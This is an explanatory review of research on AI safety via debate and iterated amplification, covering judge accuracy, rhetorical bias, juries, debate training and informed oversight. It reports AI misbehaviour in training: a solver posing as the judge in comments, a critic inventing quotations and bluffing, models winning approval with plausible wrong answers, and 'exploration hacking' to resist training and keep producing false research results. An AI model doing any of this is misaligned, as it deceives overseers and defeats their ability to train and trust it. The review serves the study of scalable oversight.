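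The study had 507 human judges across five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. Among another 80 judges, who questioned a consultant, the number who chose the true statement fell from 41 to 39. These judges' average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did among the judges who read debates.

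Debate does seem to have moved judges towards the truth, although they ended up only a little more accurate than chance. They started below 50%, so they would probably have improved even by tossing a coin, which would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. But they didn't switch at random, since debate changed the minds of 35% of those who began with the wrong answer and only 11% of those who began with the right one. In consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, much as one would expect when the consultant argues for each side equally often.

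Like an earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, the experiment sorted judges by what they believed beforehand. Most of the improvement came from judges who began with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while the other judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, though neither change was statistically significant on its own.

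Confident judges were also more accurate after debates. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61% chose the true statement, but among those who were at least 75% confident, 74% did. Developers could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, but they would have to discard many debates.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models' training data probably included the facts already, so debate could add little. The questions required specialist knowledge but no long chains of reasoning, so even the human result may not hold for debates about a complicated plan or a large program.

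### Does rhetoric sway the verdict?

Even a judge who hears all the right facts can be swayed by how a debater presents them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent, before a judge who had not read the story. The instructions allowed the debaters to interpret the facts but not invent any.

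The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in four ways. They made the speeches longer, added jargon, used faulty logic, or leaned heavily on information introduced early (a trick known as anchoring). They did this for the guilty and the innocent suspect alike and made two versions of each, which gave

4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68

debates, including one unaltered debate per story. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

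On average, the rewriting raised the altered side's share of the votes by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half the votes would win about 59%. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, so the results don't establish which tricks work.

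The researchers had also selected the debates in advance. They showed each one to six AI judges and regenerated it unless at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed AI judges, and average jargon may have less effect. But training would also favour whatever wins verdicts, so the selected debates may be closer to what a judge would face in practice, though the selection used AI judges rather than people.

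A more serious limit is that the researchers kept the opponent's words from the original debate, so nobody could point out a fallacy in the altered speeches or ask what the jargon meant. The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. An opponent who exposed the trick might therefore weaken it, although the judges who noticed may have been more careful readers.

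Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and some of the difference may come from how hard the stories were. Of the judges who explained their choice by physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons. A debate format that directed attention to physical evidence might help, but nobody has tested this in the same setting.

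### When does a critic help a weak judge?

Elasky and colleagues studied judges who can see the entire problem. One AI writes an answer and defends it. Another copy of the same model acts as a critic, deciding whether to agree and explaining why, and a weaker AI judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the first AI also defends its own answer. The tasks were programming problems, whose answers could be checked with tests, and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 with known solutions.

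The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. If 70 out of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100, the judge's accuracy is 70%, but macro-F1 is only about 41% because the score for recognising wrong answers is zero.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (percentage points) | Correct verdicts in debate where the judge checked for itself |
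|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them.

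*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the experiments, describes a program that builds trees, which are diagrams of points branching from a root. A point's subtree size is the number of points in its branch, including itself. With n points, the sizes must add up to at least 2n − 1. The total is lowest when every other point hangs directly from the root, because the root's subtree size is then n and each of the others is 1. The program rejected only totals below n, so with three points it treated a total of 3 as possible, when the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program, but with a critic it worked out the minimum, tested the case of three points and rejected the program.

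In one failed debate about a program, the critic reduced the dispute to a question that anyone could settle by reading the code. The critic correctly objected that the program gave the wrong result for an input of zero, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the program handled zero separately.

Where debate helped, it mostly made judges more accurate about wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing later rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. One good objection may therefore be enough for a judge who checks it.

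The evidence is thin, with only five pairs of models and no human judges. One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The experiments also can't show whether debate failed because the critic had no advantage or because the judge didn't check, since the two always occurred together.

### Which gap do the experiments measure?

None of these experiments measures the judgement gap directly, because none carries out the full judgement procedure. They compare a single verdict with a known answer, and that verdict can be wrong because the debater overlooked the decisive argument, because the debate was too short to include it, or because the judge heard it and still decided wrongly.

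The dismissed objection about zero is the clearest example of bad judgement, because the objection was correct and the judge had only a small question to answer. It is harder to say why 39 of Carro and colleagues' 92 judges were wrong after the debate. Perhaps the debater defending the truth chose a weak argument, or 300 words weren't enough.

Liu and colleagues come closer to isolating the judge's errors, because they changed the style of the case but kept most of the evidence the same. If people find one suspect guilty when the evidence is presented in plain language and another when the same evidence is presented in jargon, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. A person who read the whole story and checked every clue might not make that mistake, and then it would be part of the protocol gap. But full access doesn't guarantee the right answer. For each story, the researchers chose as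 the rival the innocent suspect whom readers on a puzzle website had most strongly believed guilty.

For a direct measurement, researchers would need to have people answer every small question that bears on a larger one, then compare the combined result with the truth. This would be expensive but possible for a short program or a detective story.

Measuring how often judges reach the right verdict would require known answers, because without them researchers can see that people changed their minds but not whether they should have. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 23 of 92 judges switched after a debate and 34 of 80 after a consultancy. The judges who used consultancy also gained more confidence. If nobody had known which statements were true, consultancy would have looked like the more effective method. Debates on subjective questions always have this problem.

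The known answers used to score judges can be wrong. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from specialist sources, but no outside expert checked the pairs. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, the arguments exposed cases where the official tests didn't match the instructions, so a judge who followed the instructions could have been marked wrong for a correct verdict.

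### Would a jury do better?

If single judges make mistakes, an obvious remedy is to use several. Voudouris and other researchers have suggested juries as a defence against judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. If each of three jurors is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

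More jurors would raise the majority's accuracy further. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more jurors lowers that figure.

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate separately. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Accuracy was highest when each vote was weighted by the juror's confidence, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Much of this improvement came from reading the debate. Individual accuracy in these groups rose by 13 points, and people in a similar pool were right about 61% of the time on their own. If jurors that accurate made their errors independently, a majority of three would be right about 67% of the time. The actual figure of 62.5% is lower, but 72 groups are too few to tell whether jurors tended to make the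 same errors.

Discussion didn't help the human jurors. In groups that talked after reading the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it.

Shared errors are easier to measure among AI jurors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) studies juries formed by asking the same model to judge a pair of answers several times. These juries weren't judging debates, but they show how much repeated votes can help. The paper measures the correlation between jurors' errors as ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the jurors are always right or wrong together. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. One small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% in a jury of five.

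In the model of these juries, each question has its own probability q that a juror answers it correctly. When ρ, the correlation in jurors' correctness, is high, q is near 0 or 1 for most questions, so additional jurors mostly repeat the first one's answer. With three jurors who are each right 60% of the time and ρ = 0.7, the model predicts a majority accuracy of about 60.3%, compared with 64.8% for independent jurors. Juries that combined different AI models were also less accurate than expected for independent jurors.

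Mixing models may still be useful when the jurors talk to each other. Carro and colleagues gave AI jurors either true or false beliefs about the subject and tested them in panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels made from several models. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Jurors in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in the single-model panels, and did the opposite in the mixed panels. Jurors in the mixed panels also had different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

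Independent jurors can still fail together if a debater finds a trick that works on most people. If each of 101 jurors has a 55% chance of being right about a debate, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the dishonest side then adopts a style that lowers each juror's chance by 8.6 percentage points, the average drop Liu and colleagues found, each juror has a 46.4% chance of being right and the majority is right only about 23% of the time. The jury's accuracy falls by about 61 points, compared with 8.6 for a single judge.

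## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

A judge that is accurate on the answers models ordinarily write can still fail once training favours whatever answers it accepts. If it wrongly accepts even one kind of bad answer, a model can learn to produce that kind.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with an AI judge's approval as the reward and no critic. In one pairing of model and judge, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, but late in training the judge accepted 78% of wrong ones. The model's accuracy on new problems barely changed, going from 61% to 59%. When Wang instead rewarded the same model for matching the known answers, its accuracy rose by about 5 points.

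The wrong answers looked plausible. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. One of the stronger judges accepted the solution.

Debate is meant to prevent this by training an opponent to point out such mistakes.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

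Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on competition mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which they never updated. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, as a new AI might overtake the older one supervising it.

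The same model played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and criticising one as Bob. Both could reason privately first, and the judge saw only their final text. The judge had to assess whether Alice's final answer was right, not the quality of her reasoning. Alice and Bob split the reward in proportion to the judge's eight votes.

The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which the judge voted on Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. They also estimated a ceiling on performance by rewarding Alice for matching the known answer, so she could not earn reward by fooling a judge.

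| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge's votes after Bob's critique | 4 | 74.74% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.30% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. This percentage is less certain than it looks, because the ceiling comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point lower, the same debate result would have closed 57% of the gap.

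Comparing peaks also makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice. Its accuracy fell after the peak, while accuracy under debate stayed close to its best level. Developers would need to know the right answers to stop training the baseline at its peak, and they wouldn't know them on the tasks debate is meant for. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two extra points.

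### How the judge failed without a critic

The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Like macro-F1, it is low for a judge that approves everything, even when that judge's plain accuracy is high.

In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Alice learned to pose as the judge or Bob in comments in her solutions, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of cases. She also used an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

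With Bob in the game, the coefficient stayed high for much longer and Alice didn't develop the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why debate kept the judge accurate. Two other remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy.

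The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. One critique now protected the judge less well, but when Alice could also reply to Bob, her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the ordinary judge and a single critique. Her reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge, which was already holding up without it.

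### The critic hacks the judge too

Bob also found ways to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that he won almost every early debate with long critiques, which made Alice's accuracy collapse. They stopped this with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a penalty for exceeding it. They expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

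Even with the limits, Bob mixed real objections with quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He used capitals and bold type, and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. When the judge was weakened, he invented quotations. In most runs, his instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when Alice lost. Late in training he rarely conceded, and telling him to attack from the start produced the same behaviour.

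Only Alice's first answer reaches users, so Bob doesn't have to be honest. His false objections need not prevent her training from working, as long as she still gets more reward for being right. Suppose the judge would accept a right solution 90% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time, and Bob's objections cut these figures to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but still accepts them 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If Bob's objections cut both figures to 5%, Alice's reward would no longer depend on whether she was right.

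But the word limits that restrain Bob may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. And because one model plays both parts, the model that answers users has also practised bluffing. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception to future work.

Some of the difficulty lies with the judge. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict in response to arguments.

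### Why the training studies disagree

An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), found that training debaters helped the judge, but apparently not because the debaters refuted each other. They debated questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers trained it to prefer the ones that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

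Across the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading a speech for each side by consultants who couldn't see each other's arguments. The small difference suggests that the judge mostly benefited from seeing evidence for both answers. After training, the debaters' speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words. Quotations are useful when the judge can't see the story, but they won't help a mathematics judge much, because it can already see the whole problem.

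In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. According to Kenton and colleagues, the problems were too easy, since both the solver and the judge had nearly mastered them before training. Wells and colleagues then limited the solver's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. Elasky and colleagues found, with untrained debaters, that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising right answers. A critic without that advantage may gain little from honest objections and more from persuasion. Kenton and colleagues saw similar hacking in their own mathematics study before they imposed word limits, so the two studies are more alike than they first appear.

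There is a sharper disagreement about whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training in 2026 by selecting among answers that a model had already written. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scored every pair. Choosing the best of n solutions, drawn at random with repeats allowed, selects the one ranked k-th from the bottom with probability

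(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 10 random draws instead of one, the chance of selecting the judge's favourite solution rises from 2% to 18%. The group used the same method for critiques, favouring those that most reduced the solver's chance of winning.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win and less likely to be correct. Adding a critic prevented this. But selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy on programming problems, puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the solver offer a rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

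Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary experiments, in which critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic. The results could differ because full training, unlike choosing the best of ten existing answers, can produce a trick that the original model would almost never write and can teach the model one trick that works on every problem. A fixed critic may be good enough until Alice discovers something it can't handle. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that training the critic might start to matter under stronger pressure.

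### Four claims in a safety case

Developers would need more than stable accuracy before trusting a model trained through debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline the full argument they would have to make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the system is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The sketch, written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes four claims:

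1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim is that the training gap is small. The second is that the protocol and judgement gaps are also small, and it relies on the stability condition discussed earlier.

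The fourth claim depends on how many mistakes it takes to do serious damage. Suppose sabotage requires ten bad actions, and the AI takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%. It would make one mistake on average, and if mistakes were independent, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a million. An AI that wanted to cause harm could coordinate its mistakes, so in the sketch, each period of work is isolated and the computers are reset afterwards. The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgements, which make up much of what people ask an assistant.

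### Strategies that training never tries

The first claim is hard to establish because training can settle before reaching a global equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues paired Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training to see whether later versions beat earlier ones. Both players appeared to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. This suggests that small changes no longer helped either player much, but a very different strategy might still have won.

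Training can reinforce only what a model tries. Suppose Bob almost always checks Alice's arithmetic but could win more often by testing her formula on a simple case. If he tries this in one debate in a million, and training lasts 100,000 debates, he has only about a 10% chance of ever trying it. If he never does, his performance would level off and nobody would see that he had missed a better strategy.

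A model might also avoid a strategy deliberately, which researchers call exploration hacking. Suppose a model aims to keep producing a certain kind of false research result and can identify the objection that would expose it. If it never raises that objection when playing Bob, training never rewards raising it, and the model keeps winning as Alice with the false result. Experiments in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) suggest that sufficiently capable language models could resist training in this general way.

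The scoring normally discourages such cooperation because Bob loses reward by staying silent, but this works only if both players are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues accept this condition and propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude.

In a mild test, they also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. However, she was following an instruction rather than protecting a goal of her own, and she followed it imperfectly, writing in one solution, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Lapses like this could give training correct answers to reward, whereas a model determined to avoid a strategy might never use it.

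Buhl and colleagues therefore call for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model isn't missing large rewards by leaving strategies untried. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward drops sharply, Bob has found objections that the earlier training missed. If it doesn't, that is some evidence of equilibrium, though Bob could still be deliberately holding back. Another idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model and estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. The researchers say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees, and that current techniques can't support a strong safety case of this kind.

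Even in the DeepMind experiment, where debate levelled off about 2.6 points below the ceiling, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is a training gap. Training may have failed to produce a better Bob that was possible, or this judge, with critiques this short, may not have been able to reward Alice more accurately.

### What mathematics can show

Mathematics is a sensible place to start because researchers can see when reward and accuracy diverge. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training can't improve answers to mathematics questions, it almost certainly won't work on vaguer ones. Success is less informative than failure, because mathematics problems have definite answers that an honest critic can appeal to. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to struggle much more to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question is subjective.

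The test may have been unusually hard in one respect. Even if Bob finds a flaw in Alice's reasoning, her final answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Judging the reasoning itself could be easier and might give debate a larger advantage.

Their accuracy score also leaves out most of what makes an answer helpful. A student who asks about a problem may want a hint, or an explanation of where their attempt went wrong. A solution gets full marks if its final number is correct, even if it includes neither of these or its reasoning is faulty.

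One of their side experiments suggests that persuasion may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from known answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was smaller for the model trained to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have much the same weakness on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. A model that learns to persuade the judge on mathematics might therefore also do so on questions where nobody can check the answer.

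## Does the trained model match the amplified overseer?

Iterated amplification also has a gap between the amplified overseer and the trained model. The overseer, a person working with several copies of the model, may reach an excellent answer, but users get the answer of a single model that has learned to copy the overseer or to win its approval. That model can make mistakes the overseer would not.

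### Five puzzles with known answers

The 2018 amplification experiments measured this difference on puzzles. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The program that stood in for the human could look up only a single application, but it could divide the problem into smaller ones. To find where an item lands after 20 applications, it asked a copy of the model where the item lands after 10, then where the resulting item lands after 10 more. Once the model had learned the answers for 10 applications, the overseer could supply the answers for 20.

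Christiano and colleagues report that the model trained by amplification learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that divided the questions, because a second model learned to divide them the same way.

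The trained model was always less accurate than its amplified overseer. The overseer was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because it needed several sub-answers to be correct.

The trained model answers in one step and need not divide a question into parts as the overseer does. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than dividing it. However, a model that uses a different method may also get questions wrong that the overseer's method would have answered correctly.

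### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on ten sub-answers, each wrong 1% of the time, and a single mistake spoils it. If the mistakes are independent, the answer is right with probability

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%.

If the model learns to give such answers and the next round combines ten of them, the chance of a correct answer drops to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After a third round it is about 1 in 23,000, so even a perfect copy of the overseer would nearly always be wrong.

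As in HCH, a majority vote of three independent attempts would cut the 1% error rate to about 0.03%, and the ten-part answer would then be right 99.7% of the time. But the three attempts come from one model with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the model's errors occur on questions that it gets wrong every time. Voting would remove almost all the other errors, but no number of votes would remove these, so the error rate would still be about 0.5% and the ten-part answer would be right only about 95% of the time.

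Voting also requires answers that can match. Three copies asked for the distance between two cities should agree, but three asked to plan a week in Hawaii will write different plans. Somebody then has to recognise a bad plan, which may be as hard as the original task. The 2018 program had an easier check, returning a question mark instead of an answer when the sub-answers to a puzzle were inconsistent.

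### Copying an overseer who knows more

Imitation training adjusts the model's probabilities for the possible answers to be as close as possible to the overseer's. The two can't fully match if the overseer uses information that the model lacks.

Suppose the overseer has each traveller's file and recommends Bali to those with a passport and Hawaii to those without. The model receives only the question "Where should I go?", and half the travellers have passports. The best imitation recommends each destination half the time, so it agrees with the overseer in only half the cases, however long training continues. A helpful assistant would ask about the passport, but the model doesn't learn to ask because the overseer never needed to.

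Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a general version of this. If the model sees z and the teacher also sees r, the best imitation gives answer a with probability

p\*(a | z) = E[q(a | z, r)],

where q is the teacher's probability for that answer and the average covers the values of r that are possible given z. The mismatch that remains equals the mutual information between a and r, given z. This measures how much the teacher's answer reveals about what the model can't see, and in the passport example it is one bit.

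The teacher in their experiments was a language model that could see a worked solution to each mathematics problem, not an amplified overseer. The student was the same model without the solution. The researchers cut off the student's failed attempts partway and had both the teacher and the student continue them. With the smallest model, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had originally ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage was therefore larger on the failed attempts, where it depended more on the solution that the student couldn't see.

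Training mostly on attempts that had reached the correct final answer improved the results. For the largest model, the average gain from training rose from 0.14 points to about 3.2. This method requires someone who can check final answers, but amplification is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can check.

A perfect teacher may even teach nothing, as *PAST* (2026) proves with a toy task. The student has to write ten identical digits, all 0 or all 1, but picks each digit at random and so succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher can see how one of the student's attempts ends and recommends that last digit at every position. Working alone, the teacher would write the same digit ten times and always succeed. But the student can't see the ending, so at each position it gets recommendations of 0 and 1 equally often, which matches what it already does.

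Distillation works much better when the student can learn the teacher's skill. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to imitate a program that chooses informative questions and updates its beliefs from the replies. On a film recommendation task, training raised the score from 50.4 to 90.0, while the program scored 92.9. Across this and two other tasks, training closed between 93% and 96% of the gap between the untrained models and the program.

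*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses students of a teacher that has missed part of the truth, and finds conditions under which a student matches the teacher closely but still has a large true error. A developer who measured only agreement with the teacher would count this training as a success.

### Seeking approval instead

Training the model on the overseer's approval, through reinforcement learning, changes which of the overseer's mistakes matter.

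Suppose the overseer makes a random mistake 1% of the time. A perfect imitator also gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. The overseer approves right answers 99% of the time and wrong ones 1%, so a model trained on approval maximizes its reward by always giving the right answer. But if the overseer always approves one kind of wrong answer, that answer earns an average reward of 1, compared with 0.99 for the right answer, and the model maximizes its reward by giving it every time. An imitator would not learn to give that answer unless the overseer wrote such answers too.

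Training still has to find a wrong answer that the overseer approves, but it makes many attempts. If the overseer approves one in every 1,000 bad answers, a model that tries 5,000 independently chosen bad answers has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that gets approved. The result resembles judge hacking in debate.

Hubinger points out that approval training does not, in general, lead to HCH, the ideal tree made up only of humans, because the copies of the model that advise the overseer were also trained for approval. The ideal form of approval training is a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model seeks the approval of a human who relies on other such models. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that this tree is safe.

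He also describes a version that does lead to HCH. Before seeing the model's answer, the human works out their own, then rewards the model for coming close to it. This assumes that the human's answer is good enough to be the standard. It also gives up the main attraction of approval, which is that the model might find a better answer than the human would.

### Tests on larger tasks

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used a related method to summarise books. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People could supervise each step without reading the entire book, and the researchers trained the model on human-written examples and human preferences. Its summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. The trained model still worked through the whole tree of summaries for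 every book, so the experiment is better evidence about decomposition than about replacing the tree with a single fast answer.

More recent work suggests that dividing up a task can make an AI overseer more accurate. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) had an AI judge grade an attempt to replicate a research paper against 116 criteria. They compared its grades with an expert's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.604 when the judge graded all the criteria in a single run and 0.789 when separate runs each graded a small group of them. Giving the single run the same total budget as the separate runs combined did not help (kappa was 0.598).

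In another comparison, however, judges did better grading criteria in groups of 32, with a kappa of 0.86, than one at a time, which reached 0.73 and used about 23 times as much input. Dividing the work also made it harder to mislead judges with a flattering presentation, unless the presentation was persuasive on each criterion separately. In all these tests, somebody had already written the criteria, so the judge didn't have to work out how to divide the task.

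People may benefit from an extra level of review too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, which an AI answered correctly 46.09% of the time. People were less accurate than the AI when they answered the questions, but they reached 53.12% when they criticised answers and 56.25% when they criticised the critiques. A model trained on the judgements from that extra level would still have received the wrong signal more than 40% of the time.

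In amplification, the next model can improve only if the overseer, a human assisted by AI, is better than the current model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises other models' work, improved individual people's performance but could not make the human and AI together better than the AI alone. Such a team would be a poor amplified overseer. The paper describes the evidence on assisted oversight as mixed and says it is still unclear which tasks people can usefully divide.

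*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested what repeated rounds of training add. A model trained on its own material, using puzzles about transforming strings of text, and a program checked the solutions exactly. Performance rose steadily over the rounds, but the gains did not accelerate. When both had many attempts at each puzzle, the original model overtook the trained one. Training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Amplification might do better because it would divide the puzzles into sub-questions, which this experiment did not do.

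### What the overseer doesn't know

Approval is a safe target only if the overseer knows everything relevant that the model knows about its own output. Researchers call the problem of meeting this condition "informed oversight."

Suppose a user asks for an original wedding speech and the model reproduces one from its training data. The overseer may be more capable than the model in most respects and still not recognise the speech. If the overseer rates the speech highly, training rewards copying. To detect the copying, the overseer might have to search millions of documents, though the model produced the speech almost instantly.

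Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition formally. The model produces an output y and receives a reward B(y), the overseer's estimate of the output's true value, U(y). The estimate is efficient relative to the model if, roughly, no information in the model would help predict where the estimate is wrong. Given that information, maximising an efficient B is equivalent to maximising U. The copied speech breaks the condition because B is high, U is low, and the model's weights contain the reason for the difference.

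The overseer could ask another copy of the model whether the speech is original, since the copy has the same weights. But a model can use information without being able to report it. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested for this gap by comparing how well models could detect flaws in an answer with how well they could explain them. The models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, but the results suggested that large models had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques. Those models were much weaker than current ones, so we can't infer the current size of the gap from this study.

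One proposed repair is to add a reward for an informative explanation of the output to the overseer's rating. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes the difficulty with this. Suppose the overseer gives the copied speech 9 points if it doesn't know the speech's origin and 2 if it does, and a full explanation earns 3 points. The model then gets 5 points if it admits the copying, compared with 9 if it says nothing. The repair works only if the reward for explaining is larger than the drop in the rating.

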